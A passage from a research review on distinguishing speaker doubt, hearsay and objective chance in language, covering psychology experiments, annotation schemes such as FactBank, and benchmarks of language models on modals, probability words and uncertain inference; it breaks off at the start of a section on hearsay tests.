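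The other two studies tested whether the wording changes how people think. In one, 374 people recruited online completed sentences such as "I am 60% sure that" and "I think there is a 60% chance that" with any event they liked. They then rated their own events on a short version of the scale. The score, knowability minus randomness, can run from −6 to 6. It was 0.45 higher after phrases like "I am 60% sure that". When two judges who hadn't seen the phrases rated the events, the difference was 0.80. The effect is real but small, since the phrase and the other experimental variables together explained only 3% of the variation in people's own ratings and 5% in the judges'.

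In the last study, 299 students estimated how likely it was that their friend Tom had worn a cap the day before. They had a vague or clearer memory of seeing him in a lecture, and knew that he wore a cap either a few times a week or almost every day. Those who completed "I am __% sure" gave more weight to the memory, and those who completed "I'd say there is a __% chance" gave more weight to Tom's habits. The wording had no reliable effect on the average estimate. These shifts in weight accounted for about 3% and 4% of the variance, compared with 20% for the habit information itself.

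The examples of Tom's cap and Chip's vest both concern past events, so they are cases of doubt. But "there is a 90% chance" is good English for both, because the speaker can use *chance* to show that they are reasoning from how often something happens. Sorting sentences by whether they contain *sure* or *chance* would therefore not separate doubt from objective chance.

An experiment with children gives better evidence that people distinguish a fixed outcome from an open one. Ülkümen and colleagues cite this 2006 experiment by Elizabeth Robinson and others, in which four- to six-year-olds made different choices about a chance event that had not happened yet and one that had happened out of sight. The two cases are like a die that has not been thrown and one that has already landed under a cup. The experiment studied the children's choices and did not examine how they put uncertainty into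 words.

### Knowable matters get more extreme probabilities

Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, found that people also give probabilities closer to 0% or 100% when a matter seems more knowable. For example, if one player is 25% stronger than the other, most people would presumably be more confident that the stronger player will win at chess than at poker, where luck seems to matter more.

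For these studies they turned the ten ratings into one score by reversing the four randomness items and averaging. They then used a formula that relates judged probability to the strength of the evidence:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *k* × ln(*a* / *b*).

Here *p* is the judged probability of A rather than B, and *a* and *b* are the person's ratings of how strong each side is. The left-hand side is the log odds. *k* measures how sensitive the probability is to a difference in strength. If *k* is 0, *p* is always 50%. If *k* is 1 and A is rated twice as strong as B, the odds are two to one, or 67%. A larger *k* gives a more extreme probability from the same ratings.

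In one study, 199 people judged which of two American cities had been warmer in the previous year, either on average or on an arbitrary day. They also rated how warm each city is. The estimated *k* was 2.17 for the yearly average and 1.53 for the single day. If one city is rated twice as warm as the other, the odds that it was warmer are judged to be 2^2.17 = 4.5 for the year and 2^1.53 = 2.9 for the day, or probabilities of 82% and 74%.

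A single day's temperature is harder to predict, so more caution about it is reasonable. A stronger test keeps the question the same. Tannenbaum and colleagues had 100 students predict a series of Xs and Os, telling half to find the pattern and the other half that a computer generated the letters at random. Both groups then answered the same questions about city temperatures on the coming 1 July. The pattern group had a *k* of 1.44 and the random group 0.97, which correspond to judged probabilities of 73% and 66% for a ratio of two. The instructions didn't reliably change the combined knowability score, although the random group gave higher ratings on the randomness items. The result is suggestive but needs a larger replication.

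The correlational evidence is stronger. Across 12 topics, from the size of oceans to football matches, the average knowability rating and *k* correlated at 0.88. Among 150 college basketball fans, predictions were 3.7 percentage points further from 50% for each extra point of rated knowability. Fans who rated the games as more knowable weren't reliably better at picking winners.

Natural sentences about knowable events will therefore tend to express more confidence than those about random events. This is a problem for anyone collecting both kinds, because a classifier could separate them by the strength of the claim alone.

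### "I am uncertain" and "it is uncertain"

In their 1982 essay *Variants of Uncertainty*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished *internal* uncertainty, which people attribute to their own minds, from *external* uncertainty, which they attribute to the world. They suggested that "my probability is" fits the internal kind and "the probability is" the external kind, but did not test this. Løhre and Teigen tested it in 2016 with sentences such as "I am 70% certain" and "It is 70% certain". The *I* versions seemed to reflect the speaker's personal views, while the *it* versions seemed more objective.

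Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, argue that the contrast between *I* and an impersonal subject is not the same as the contrast between knowable and random uncertainty. They asked 192 people to rate eight sentences that gave rain tomorrow a probability of 80%. Each sentence combined *I* or an impersonal subject with a confidence or a likelihood word. On a four-point scale of objectivity, the impersonal versions scored 0.99 higher, while the choice between *certain* and *probability* had no reliable effect. On a second four-point scale, people rated whether the speaker was thinking about today's signs or about how often such signs bring rain. Likelihood words moved this rating 0.13 points towards frequency, and the subject of the sentence made no difference.

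Teigen and Løhre replied that the grammatical subject shows who or what is uncertain, so it does mark the source of uncertainty. They also objected that "I think there is an 80% probability" contains two expressions of uncertainty, while "I am 80% certain" contains only one.

A speaker's uncertainty can be about the world and still seem knowable. For example, someone who says "I am 80% sure that Aaron will finish the project on time" may be picturing the steps Aaron has to take. But an effect of 0.13 points is weak evidence that hearers pick this up from the wording. The much larger effect of *I* against *it* matters for anyone building test sentences. If all the doubt sentences begin "I'm not sure" and all the chance sentences begin "There is a chance", they also differ in whether they sound like somebody's opinion.

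### When people don't separate the two

*Modeling the Subjective Perception of Uncertainty* poses a more serious challenge. Lob and Frey tested 185 people, varying knowable and random uncertainty separately in written scenarios and in lotteries. In an investment scenario, for example, they told participants that outcomes in the current market were unpredictable, but that historical data and market analyses were available. An increase in either kind of uncertainty raised participants' ratings of both, and the two ratings were strongly correlated. If people perceived the two kinds separately, less information should have raised only the rating for missing knowledge, and a less predictable market only the rating for randomness.

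The results may differ partly because of how the questions were worded. Lob and Frey had people rate how much of their uncertainty came from a lack of knowledge, on a scale from "not at all" to "very much", while the ten-item scale is about how knowable the event is. If a situation feels more uncertain overall, people may report more of both kinds of uncertainty, even if they could say which kind was greater. In the student study by Ülkümen and colleagues, knowability and randomness ratings had a weak negative correlation for most events. Still, Lob and Frey's two-item measure performed as well as the longer scale or better, which is a reason not to dismiss their result as a matter of wording.

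So asking annotators "how much uncertainty of each kind is there?" may mostly measure how uncertain the sentence feels. It is probably safer to ask concrete questions about whether the outcome is already fixed and whether anybody could look it up now. Keeping the individual answers would also help, because a majority label hides disagreement. When Ülkümen and colleagues asked which speaker was thinking "Brian parks in lot C on most days", only 61% chose the one who said *chance*.

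Annotators would need a separate question for hearsay, but these experiments give little guidance on it because none had a hearsay condition. The newspaper study came closest because it included statements about other people's uncertainty. Confidence words appeared in 41% of first-person statements and 27% of the rest. The coders recorded whose uncertainty each statement described, but not whether the claim itself came from a source.

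One pair in the listener study also involved a report. Miguel is "80% sure" that the Warriors won last night, and Noah thinks there is "an 80% chance". When asked who was trying to recall a result he had read in the newspaper, 85% of the students chose Miguel. They matched this second-hand knowledge with the same phrase as Derek's memory of seeing Chip. But neither speaker mentioned a newspaper, so the result doesn't show how people understand *reportedly*. The human data on hearsay wording come from other work, such as studies of Turkish verb endings that mark indirect evidence.

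## What annotated corpora record and what they merge

Many researchers who train probes take their labelled sentences from annotated corpora, collections of text in which people have marked some property of each sentence or event. For uncertainty, the labels usually describe how factual an event is, which sense a modal has, or which words make a sentence uncertain. Nobody designed these labels to separate doubt, hearsay and chance.

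To check that a label means the same thing to different people, corpus builders give two annotators the same items and compute Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the two agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. If they agree on 90% of items and random labelling would give 50%, kappa is 0.8. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than random.

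### FactBank and the source of a claim

FactBank, Brandeis University's corpus of news reports, comes closest to separating doubt from hearsay. *From structure to interpretation* (Saurí and Pustejovsky, 2008) describes 208 documents containing 8,837 events. The version released a year later has about 9,500 events (Saurí and Pustejovsky, 2009, *FactBank 1.0 Corpus documentation*).

Each label has two parts. The first marks the event as certain (CT), probable (PR), possible (PS) or unknown (U). The second marks whether the event is presented as happening (+), not happening (−) or neither (u). Something the author presents as a fact is CT+, and something that may be the case is PS+. Before choosing a label, annotators remove modals and negation to leave the core proposition.

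FactBank gives an event a separate value for each source. *FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines* (Saurí, 2008) uses the example "AT&T said it would double its assets". The doubling is CT+ for AT&T but Uu for the author, who only reports the claim. Replacing *said* with *knew* makes the doubling CT+ for both. If the sentence instead says that a newspaper reported AT&T's statement, the doubling is Uu for both the author and the newspaper, and CT+ only for AT&T as the newspaper describes it.

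By these rules, "The neighbour said that the parcel is in the hall" is CT+ for the neighbour and Uu for the author, while "The parcel might be in the hall" is PS+ for the author. "Reportedly, the parcel is in the hall" gets only the author's Uu, because under the guidelines a source can be introduced by a verb, a noun, an adjective or *according to*, but not by an adverb. *Apparently* gets PR+ for the author, because the guidelines treat it as suggesting some certainty as well as a report.

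The trouble is that Uu covers much more than hearsay. An event also gets this label from a source who

- does not know whether it happened, as in "John does not know whether Mary came";
- has no idea that it might have happened;
- mentions it as the content of an order, a plan or a promise;
- makes it depend on an *if*, even if the sentence also contains *most probably*;
- says only that somebody had the right to do it, as in a sentence about how many reservists the president *could* call up.

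"I don't know whether the parcel is in the hall" clearly expresses speaker doubt, but it has the same author label, Uu, as the *reportedly* sentence. Finding hearsay in FactBank therefore requires looking for events labelled Uu for the author and CT+ for somebody else.

The guidelines separate Uu from PS with a test much like adding "but I know it is false". An uncommitted author can continue the AT&T sentence with either "and so it did" or "but it didn't happen". An author who has said that something *may* happen can't then deny it outright, but can add that it probably won't. The die sentence gives the same result as the parcel sentence with *might*, so it is also PS+.

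The annotators, linguistics students, agreed well. Kappa was 0.88 for finding the words that introduce sources, 0.95 for identifying the sources, and 0.82 for the factuality values (0.81 in the documentation for the released version), each measured on 30% to 40% of the corpus. By comparison, a 2007 project by Rubin that sorted statements into five levels of certainty reached 0.15, and 0.41 after stricter instructions.

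FactBank's high annotator agreement comes partly from two rules. Annotators had to treat all sources as equally reliable, whether the source on bird flu was an expert or the Chinese government, and they had to ignore everything outside the sentence. The agreement therefore shows that people can apply the scheme consistently, but not that ordinary readers understand the sentences that way.

Saurí and Pustejovsky reviewed the disagreements in a tenth of the corpus and found that about two thirds were real ambiguities. A common ambiguity was how much of a sentence to attribute to a source. In one sentence, police want to question a woman who allegedly travelled with a suspect, "according to an investigator". The investigator may be the source for both the police's wish and the journey, or only for the journey.

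Earlier corpora recorded some of this information in other forms. The MPQA Opinion Corpus has chains of sources but allows only one relevant source per event, and it marks statements as objective or subjective instead of grading their certainty. The Penn Discourse TreeBank bases the degree of factuality on the type of verb, so anything after a verb of communication counts as asserted, whether the verb is *say* or *suggest*.

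### One score per event

Later projects replaced the categories with a number and often the trained annotators with crowd workers. Jiang and de Marneffe (2021), in *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors*, put seven factuality sets on one scale, from −3 for an event that did not happen to 3 for one that did. Five of the sets other than FactBank were:

| Set | Items in their experiments | Text |
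|---|---|---|
| UW | 13,644 | News |
| UDS-IH2 (Universal Decompositional Semantics) | 27,289 | Blogs, emails and other web text |
| CommitmentBank | 556 | News, fiction and conversation |
| MegaVeridicality | 5,026 | Artificial sentences such as "Someone was misinformed that something happened" |
| Ross and Pavlick | 2,508 | Short sentences from ten genres |

Each event has one score, for how factual it is according to the author, so AT&T's own view isn't recorded. The scores for reported events also depend on who annotates them. When crowd workers with minimal instructions re-annotated part of FactBank, they often rated an event after *say* as factual where the trained annotators had called it neutral. In one UDS sentence, Iraqi authorities announced that they had "busted up" three terrorist cells. The busting has a score of 2.625, higher than the 2.25 for the announcement itself. Under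 FactBank's rules, the author would be uncommitted. Presumably the annotators trusted the authorities, or thought that a news agency wouldn't pass on a claim it doubted.

In UW, by contrast, "come" in "Those plates may have come from a machine shop" has a score of 1.4. Average scores can therefore make a hearsay sentence look much more certain than a sentence with *may*, even when the author of the hearsay sentence hasn't endorsed what it reports.

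It can also get exactly the same score. Suppose five people rate two sentences as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Sentence | Ratings | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| The parcel might be in the hall | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.4 |
| Reportedly, the parcel is in the hall | 3, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 1.4 |

The raters of the first sentence agree that the speaker is weakly committed. Of those who read the second, two trust whoever made the report, two notice that the speaker hasn't endorsed it, and one is in between. A probe that predicts the mean perfectly could give both sentences the same value, so its accuracy wouldn't be evidence either way about whether the model represents doubt and hearsay differently. The individual ratings would help distinguish the two, but a wide spread doesn't prove hearsay, because people also disagree about *might*.

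Turning FactBank's categories into numbers causes the same problem at the middle of the scale. "I don't know whether the parcel is in the hall" and "Reportedly, the parcel is in the hall" are both neutral for the author, the first because she doesn't know and the second because she is reporting someone else's claim.

CommitmentBank has a narrower purpose. It contains clauses that follow a verb such as *believe* or *say*, where that verb is in the scope of a negation, a question, a modal or an *if*. None of the three example sentences would qualify, but "The neighbour might have said that the parcel is in the hall" would. Here *might* concerns whether the neighbour said this, and the parcel's location is hearsay, but a single commitment score covers both.

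Context can override a sentence's wording. *Believe* normally leaves open whether the clause after it is true, but in "Annabel could hardly believe that she had a daughter about to go to university", people gave that clause a score of 2.38, evidently because they read the sentence as expressing surprise. Human scores are therefore useful for studying what readers infer, but they are a poor basis for labels that should depend only on the marker.

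### Lists of uncertainty cues

Other researchers label the type of wording that makes a sentence uncertain. Szarvas and colleagues (2012) proposed a taxonomy meant to work across subjects and genres. According to *On Fact and Frequency* (van de Sande, Acar and colleagues, 2025), it divides epistemic uncertainty into *possible* and *probable*, and hypothetical uncertainty into conditionals ("if ... then"), statements of belief ("I believe") and statements that something is under investigation ("examine"). Wei and colleagues (2013) adapted the scheme to social media, where the investigation class was rare. They added a class for questions and another for vague references to outside sources, which other researchers call *weasels*.

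*Reportedly* fits the weasel class because it refers to a source without naming one. "The neighbour said that the parcel is in the hall" is also hearsay, but it falls outside the class because it names its source. The belief class instead merges hearsay with doubt. Van de Sande and colleagues include in it both "I believe", which expresses the speaker's own view, and "it is thought", which reports the view of unnamed others. A probe trained on this class would therefore have one label for both.

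Researchers also classify individual words differently. Van de Sande and colleagues give *could* as an example of the probable class, while Saurí lists it with *may* and *might* under possibility.

Their own set began with 211 false claims about climate. For each of three language models, they kept only the claims that the model correctly classified as false (110 to 181 per model) and rewrote each in six ways: as possible, probable, conditional, believed, questioned or vaguely attributed. They took the ten most common cues for each class from existing corpora, had a language model do the rewriting, and checked the results by hand. Because the class of each sentence is fixed in advance, there is no annotator agreement to measure. For probing, this set has an advantage over news text because the same claim appears with both *possible* wording and weasel wording, although the marker itself still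 differs.

### Modal senses

Corpora of modal senses record what a modal is about. Ruppenhofer and Rehbein (2012) annotated English modals in a scheme that separates epistemic uses from root uses such as permission. Rubinstein and colleagues (2013) also recorded the strength, evidence and attitude involved. Because their scheme separates strength from evidence, it matches the split between commitment and source better than a choice between root and epistemic does.

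EPOS, which Zhou and colleagues built in 2015 from European Parliament proceedings and film subtitles, is labelled automatically by rules that assign each sense from paraphrase patterns. In a made-up example, a *may* that matches "perhaps" would be epistemic and one that matches "is allowed to" would be root. The rules label many sentences with little effort but introduce errors, as Başar and colleagues point out. They count 875 epistemic and 134 root examples of *may*, and 637 and 417 of *must*. A probe that called every *may* epistemic would be right 87% of the time, so the baseline for accuracy on *may* is 87%, not 50%.

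A smaller set by Tulling and colleagues (2021) is more useful for comparing senses while keeping the wording fixed. It has 160 items, 40 for each combination of *may* or *must* with an epistemic or root sense. A context sentence establishes the sense. The sentence with the modal then has the same wording for both senses through the end of the relevant clause, except for a verb that introduces that clause. Twenty-five adults confirmed that the items have the intended senses. The set contrasts knowledge with permission and does not cover hearsay or chance, but changing the context around a fixed clause would work for them too.

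### The three example sentences under each scheme

The table applies the published rules to the three sentences. Except where a scheme mentions the marker itself, the entries are inferences from those rules, not annotators' labels.

| Scheme | The parcel might be in the hall | Reportedly, the parcel is in the hall | The die may land six |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactBank, value for the author | Possible (PS+) | Uncommitted (Uu) | Possible (PS+) |
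| UW and UDS | One score | One score, often high for reports | One score |
| CommitmentBank | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Szarvas taxonomy with the weasel class | Possible | Weasel | Possible |
| Root or epistemic (Ruppenhofer and Rehbein, EPOS) | Epistemic | No modal, so no label | Epistemic |
| Probability words | One probability | No probability | One probability |

Every annotation scheme with categories that cover both speaker doubt and objective chance puts them in the same category. Only the taxonomy with the weasel class has a separate label for hearsay.

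The last row refers to work that maps phrases to numbers. Sileo and Moens (2022), in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, took the median probabilities that 123 survey participants gave to 19 expressions, such as 0.90 for "highly likely". They matched these to UNLI, a dataset with about 55,000 training pairs of sentences in which people had judged how probable the second sentence is given the first. Two researchers checked 100 examples from each of the three resulting tasks and reached Fleiss's kappas of 0.68 to 0.71. Two of the tasks attach randomly chosen probabilities to statements such as "John went to the kitchen". John either went or he didn't, so the wording suggests doubt, but the calculation treats the statements as independent chance events.

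Newer datasets more often separate source from commitment. The 2026 test set by Du, Wastl and colleagues does this, although its labels describe only the wording. FactBank is older but still the better resource for anyone who needs a separate degree of commitment for each person mentioned.

### The missing label for chance

None of the schemes in the table has a label for objective chance. FactBank's rules also require annotators to judge each sentence alone, so they cannot use context to add one. If one sentence says that the die is already under the cup and the next says "The die may show a six", annotators mark the second PS+, just as they would if nobody had thrown the die yet.

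The underlying TimeBank annotation records tense, but tense doesn't solve this problem. A search for possible future events would return the guidelines' example of the United States extending a naval quarantine, which depends on a government's decision rather than a random process.

The nearest thing to a label for chance comes from work on modal senses. In 2021, Valentina Pyatkin and colleagues built on the scheme of Rubinstein and colleagues to link modal expressions to the events they modify. They separate what is possible given somebody's knowledge from what is possible given the state of the world. The die sentence could go in the second class, but that class is too broad to stand for chance because it could also include a sentence about which plants can grow in a certain soil, which need not involve anything random.

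Collections of probability problems contain clear cases of objective chance. Sileo and Moens cite one in which somebody draws a blue marble from a bag of 4 white and 8 blue marbles, then draws a second marble. The probability that the second is white is 4/11, or about 36%. But these collections have no matching problems in which the marble is already in somebody's closed hand, or in which a friend reports its colour. A probe trained to distinguish such problems from the *might* sentences in FactBank could succeed by detecting numbers and mentions of marbles.

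## Tests of model output with modals and probability words

Testers can avoid asking annotators to judge how certain a sentence sounds by writing a short story in which only one wording fits, then checking whether the language model picks it. Most tests of this kind use *may*, *must*, *might* or *probably*. They measure whether a model matches the strength of a claim to the evidence, or whether it recognises what follows from the claim.

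### Choosing between *may* and *has to*

Li and colleagues tested word choice with stories adapted from research on children. In one story, a peanut is in one of three boxes. One version rules out the black and purple boxes, so the peanut *has to* be in the blue one. The other version rules out only the black box, so the peanut *may* be in the blue one.

The 150 stories come from five templates, one of which is a whodunnit. Fifty are plain, fifty begin with a solved example, and fifty require the model to infer where something would be if an earlier event hadn't happened. Every story comes in both versions and with three answer formats: the model supplies the missing word, the number of the right word, or the number of the right sentence. That makes 900 questions for each of the eight models.

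Li and colleagues reported both ordinary accuracy and paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model got both versions right. Random guessing would give 50% ordinary accuracy and 25% paired accuracy. Because the two versions have opposite answers, a model that gets exactly one right has almost certainly given the same answer to both. The last column below estimates how often that happened, as twice the difference between ordinary and paired accuracy.

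| Model | Accuracy (%) | Paired accuracy (%) | Same answer to both versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 51.2 | 2.4 | 98 |
| Llama3-8B | 55.1 | 11.8 | 87 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 55.2 | 11.8 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 | 45.1 | 54 |
| Llama3-70B | 79.6 | 59.1 | 41 |
| Qwen2-72B | 82.3 | 64.7 | 35 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 91.1 | 82.2 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.3 | 90.7 | 9 |

Qwen2-7B's accuracy was about what guessing would give, but its paired accuracy was far below that level. Ruling out a second box hardly ever changed its answer. Qwen2.5-72B got both versions right in nine pairs out of ten.

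The models did better when *has to* was correct than when *may* was. Li and colleagues' regression coefficients imply that the odds of a right answer were 2.4 to 7.3 times as high, depending on the model family. In the Llama3 family, the coefficients attribute the whole gap to the 70B model. Li and colleagues conclude that models have a weaker grasp of possibility than of necessity. However, a model that favored *has to* regardless of the story would produce the same gap, and the paired scores show that several of these models often gave the same answer to both items in a pair.

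The two possible errors also differ in seriousness. "The peanut may be in the blue box" is still true when the peanut has to be there, just weaker than it could be. But if the peanut could still be in the purple box, "The peanut has to be in the blue box" claims more than anyone knows. The models did worse on the stories where a mistake means overclaiming.

The wording of the task also affected performance. Models in all four families did best when choosing between whole sentences. Qwen2.5-72B did worse on the stories that began with a solved example, although the example was meant to help.

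Li and colleagues didn't give their own stories to human participants. In the earlier research with children, adults scored 97% to 100% on similar tasks, and four- and five-year-olds had a basic understanding of the two modals. The models Li and colleagues tested all date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current models, but the paired design is still useful.

### Choosing between *know*, *believe* and *doubt*

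The second experiment varies evidence and commitment, the two dimensions of Boye's scheme. The model reads a story in which it witnesses a series of events. In one story, Hannah leaves the hall and Amelia then moves some corn from a drawer to a bathtub. The model then completes sentences such as "I ___ the corn is in the bathtub" with *know*, *believe* or *doubt*. The correct answer is *know* for facts it has witnessed, *believe* for a well-supported prediction (such as that Hannah will look in the drawer), and *doubt* for a statement that the story doesn't support.

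The test used 30 stories, each with eight statements and the same three answer formats. Guessing would get a third of the answers right. Accuracy ranged from 36.4% for Llama3.1-8B to 72.8% for Llama3.1-70B. Qwen2.5-72B, the best model at choosing between *may* and *has to*, scored only 60.8%. It got all eight statements of a story right 5.6% of the time, and Qwen2-72B 4.4%. The other six models never did. All four families did much better on facts than on predictions about where a person would look.

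Some of these errors may come from the answer key. Someone who has just watched the corn go into the bathtub doesn't *doubt* that it is in a box, because she knows it isn't. "I know Hannah will look in the drawer" also sounds fine to anyone who saw her leave before the corn moved. Without human scores on the same questions, it's hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from bad English and how much from a strict key.

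The evidence in these stories is either seen or inferred. Nobody reports anything to the model, so the experiment doesn't cover hearsay.

### Inference with *probably*

Hasan and colleagues tested which conclusions models draw from uncertain sentences. Their July 2026 benchmark has 14,320 questions built on thirteen inference patterns, ten valid and three invalid. A model reads one or more premises and answers Yes or No.

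One of the invalid patterns infers "probably both A and B" from "probably A" and "probably B". If *probably* means a probability above one half, a fair die about to be thrown provides a counterexample.

1. The die will probably land below five. Four faces out of six qualify, so the probability is 4/6.
2. It will probably land above two. Again four faces qualify, so the probability is 4/6.
3. Both are true only if it lands on three or four, which has a probability of 2/6.

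Both premises are true and the conclusion is false. If A has probability *a* and B has probability *b*, the probability of both together is at least *a* + *b* − 1 and at most the smaller of the two. If *a* and *b* are both 0.8, the minimum is 0.6 and the conclusion follows. But *probably* doesn't imply a probability as high as 0.8. The reverse inference, from "probably both" to "probably A", is valid because two things together can't be more probable than either one alone.

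Across all 29 models and all versions of the question, accuracy on the invalid pattern was 42.8%, the lowest for any pattern. Accuracy also depended on details irrelevant to the logic. On plain questions such as "Is it true that …?", Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the inference 96.5% of the time when the premises were about two people going to one party, but only 56.5% of the time when they were about one person doing two things. Qwen3-14B dropped from 100% to 4%. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 31B were right at least 99% of the time with both kinds of premises.

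To detect models that tend to answer Yes regardless of the question, the benchmark also asks negated questions such as "Is it false that …?", which reverse the official answer. Hasan and colleagues compute two average accuracies across valid and invalid patterns, one for questions whose answer is Yes and one for questions whose answer is No. The lower average is the model's *competence floor*. A model that always answers Yes has a floor of 0, and one that picks Yes or No at random with equal probability has a floor of 0.5.

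| Model | Valid, plain (Yes) | Valid, negated (No) | Invalid, plain (No) | Invalid, negated (Yes) | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.977 | 0.761 | 0.980 | 0.372 | 0.675 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.892 | 0.762 | 0.870 | 0.248 | 0.570 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 0.406 | 0.863 | 0.909 | 0.169 | 0.287 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.997 | 0.160 | 0.030 | 0.878 | 0.095 |

Qwen3-0.6B nearly always outputs Yes, and Granite leans towards No. Their overall accuracies of 54.8% and 60.7% do not show these tendencies. Only 9 of the 29 models have a floor above 0.5, and Hasan and colleagues conclude that most models answer from a fixed bias instead of following the logic.

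That conclusion seems right for small models. It is less convincing for the strongest ones, because their lowest scores come mostly from negated questions about invalid inferences, where the official answer is open to dispute. For example, given the premise "Savir might be at the party" and the question "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?", the benchmark counts Yes as correct. But the premise leaves open whether he will probably come, so No is a reasonable reply.

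"Is it invalid to conclude that …?" doesn't have this problem, since it is directly about the inference. Gemma 4 31B scored 100% (rounded) on the questions with *valid* and *invalid*, 85% with *true* and *false*, and 87% with *correct* and *incorrect*. A model that missed only the disputed questions would score about 87%. The disputed questions don't explain every difference between wordings, since GPT-oss-120B scored 63% with *valid* and *invalid* and 85% with *true* and *false*.

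"Does it not follow that …?" causes a different problem because English speakers often use such questions to invite agreement, so a Yes can mean that it does follow. Accuracy on this form was 29.2% across all models, and Gemma 4 31B, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each scored at least 60 points lower on it than on other negated forms. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity.

On plain questions alone, ten models do better than chance on both valid and invalid patterns. The lower of the two scores is 0.98 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.87 for Opus 4.7. Qwen3-0.6B still scores only 0.03, so its bias doesn't depend on negation.

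These scores also come from quick answers, because Hasan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, set it to the lowest level for GPT-oss, and counted only the first word of each answer. An earlier paper, *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024), suggests that reasoning can affect scores. It tested another group of 29 models on inferences with *if*, *might* and *must*. Asking Claude 3 Opus to reason first raised its accuracy from 74% to about 90%. Without reasoning, the best score was 89.5%, for Llama 3.1 405B, and several small models did no better than guessing.

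Almost all of those models accepted a *might* version of the conjunction mistake: the keys might be upstairs and they might be downstairs, so they might be both upstairs and downstairs. Holliday and colleagues also used an argument of this form:

- Either the dog is in the house or it must be in the garden.
- It isn't true that the dog must be in the garden.
- So the dog is in the house.

The conclusion doesn't follow. The second premise can be true merely because nobody knows where the dog is, so accepting the argument means treating that lack of knowledge as information about the dog. Many models accepted the argument, but they rejected the version with "The dog might not be in the garden" as the second premise, although they also accepted that *not must* and *might not* are equivalent. The study's GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 models are now old. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 are much more recent,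 but newer Claude models have replaced them too.

### Matching words to numbers

Tests can also match probability words to numbers. In Sileo and Moens's 2022 tasks, a model has to prefer the phrase closest to the correct probability over one that is at least 40 percentage points off, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-2 scored 50.1% on combinations of simple statements and 45.6% on everyday inferences, and RoBERTa scored 63.4% and 53.2%. The two researchers who tried the tasks scored 97% and 89.5%. After training on the same kind of question, RoBERTa reached 97.8% and 84.4%, but after training on the combinations alone it scored only 61.2% on the everyday inferences. Both models date from 2019 and are much smaller than current ones, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

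Two years later, larger models did well at a similar task. Belem and colleagues tested ten models on 14 expressions, and seven agreed with a group of 94 people more closely than individual people did on average. These models, which include GPT-4 and Llama 3, are now old as well.

Agreement with people is a loose standard, because people don't agree closely with each other. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and models express uncertainty, reports a range of 17% to 89% for *possible*, with an average of 42%. People also read a higher probability into the same phrase when the event is common. Belem and colleagues found that models give lower estimates when a statement is false, and this bias was by far the largest for *possible*, the word with this wide range. The estimates for true and false statements differed by 49.5 points with *possible*,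 compared with about 6 for most models with *uncertain*.

Newer models have a related problem with their own hedges. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model the same question repeatedly and measured its confidence by how rarely its other answers contradicted the original one. They then averaged the confidence behind each marker, such as "I think". When they used these averages to predict GPT-5's confidence in new sentences, the typical error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.11 within one task and 0.26 when the averages came from a different task. A marker that stands for high confidence in one set of questions may therefore stand for less in another.

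This way of measuring confidence doesn't separate ignorance from chance. A model can assign the correct probability to each face of a die and still give a different answer each time it guesses a roll. Its measured confidence is then as low as on a trivia question whose answer it never learned.

### Why ignorance and chance get the same score

The same problem affects the tests of *may*, *must* and *probably*. The peanut story seems to be about ignorance, since the peanut is already in one of the boxes. If a machine were instead about to drop a peanut into one of three boxes at random, and the black box were shut, "The peanut may end up in the blue box" would be correct and "The peanut has to end up in the blue box" would be wrong, as before. A model could get every question right in both stories whether or not it distinguishes a hidden peanut from one that hasn't fallen yet.

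The right answer is *may* however the peanut got into its box, which the original story leaves out. Somebody may have chosen the box by rolling a die, but that chance event would now be over, leaving only ignorance of where the peanut is.

The die example works the same way once the die has landed under a cup. For a player who hasn't looked, the probabilities are unchanged, but they now describe her credence instead of chance. The inference from "probably A" and "probably B" fails for the same reason as before the throw. Valid inferences also stay valid, so a model could score perfectly on the benchmark while ignoring the difference between credence and chance. Hasan and colleagues' own questions are mostly about whether people will come to a party, which is neither a settled fact nor the result of a random process.

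Belem and colleagues' statements include both "her boss has two pets", which is already true or false, and "her flight will land around 6pm", which is still open. They pooled the two kinds, and they note that they didn't examine whether "I am almost certain" and "I believe it is almost certain" express different types of uncertainty. Their data could easily be split by kind of statement, but similar numbers for both kinds wouldn't show that a model fails to distinguish them. If *likely* means about 70% for both pets and flights, a competent speaker should also give similar numbers.

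A useful test question has different answers for ignorance and chance. For example, the answer to "Could somebody find out now by opening the boxes?" is yes for the hidden peanut and no for the one that the machine hasn't dropped yet. A model that answers correctly can distinguish the two situations, at least when asked. It might still process the word *may* identically in both stories and work out the difference only when it reaches the question. Detecting that requires examining the model's activations. Başar and colleagues have used activations to study how models separate the senses of *may* and *must*.

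## Tests of model output with hearsay and with stated odds

Jhang tested hearsay by comparing how far a model's estimate of a statement's probability moves after "Here is something else you learned:" with how far it moves after "Someone said that". The peanut stories and the questions about *probably* contain no hearsay.

### How far a report moves an estimate

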